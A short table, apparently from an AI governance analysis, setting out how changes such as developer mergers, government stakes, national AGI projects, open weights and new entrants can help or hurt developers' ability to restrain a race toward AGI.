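| Change | Helps restraint when | Hurts restraint when |
|---|---|---|
| Merger between developers | The new company bears most of the harm it causes, or laggards merge to match a leader | The leader buys rivals and no longer fears retaliation |
| Government stakes in every developer | The government has enough control to slow them all | The stakes are small, or the government wants the profits |
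| Single Western project | Racing between Western companies is the main danger and outsiders can still check the project | It provokes China, hides its failings or can't afford politically to pause |
| Two national projects | Both governments want a deal and need control of their developers to keep it | Hostility between them outweighs the benefit of having fewer parties |
| Promise to assist a rival close to AGI | Someone independent decides when the conditions are met | Rivals race to be the one assisted, or trust a promise that nobody enforces |
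| New developer behind the frontier | It reduces the prize for being first | It cuts the leaders' ordinary profits, or a long pause lets it reach the frontier |
| New developer at the frontier | A common rule binds it as soon as it arrives | It stays outside the agreement and can overtake the members |
| Open weights and distillation | Followers depend on new models from the leaders, so a pause slows them too | Models near the danger point are already public |
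| Cautious newcomer | It replaces a reckless developer, or wins often enough to matter | It adds to the race, shows others what to copy or loses its caution |
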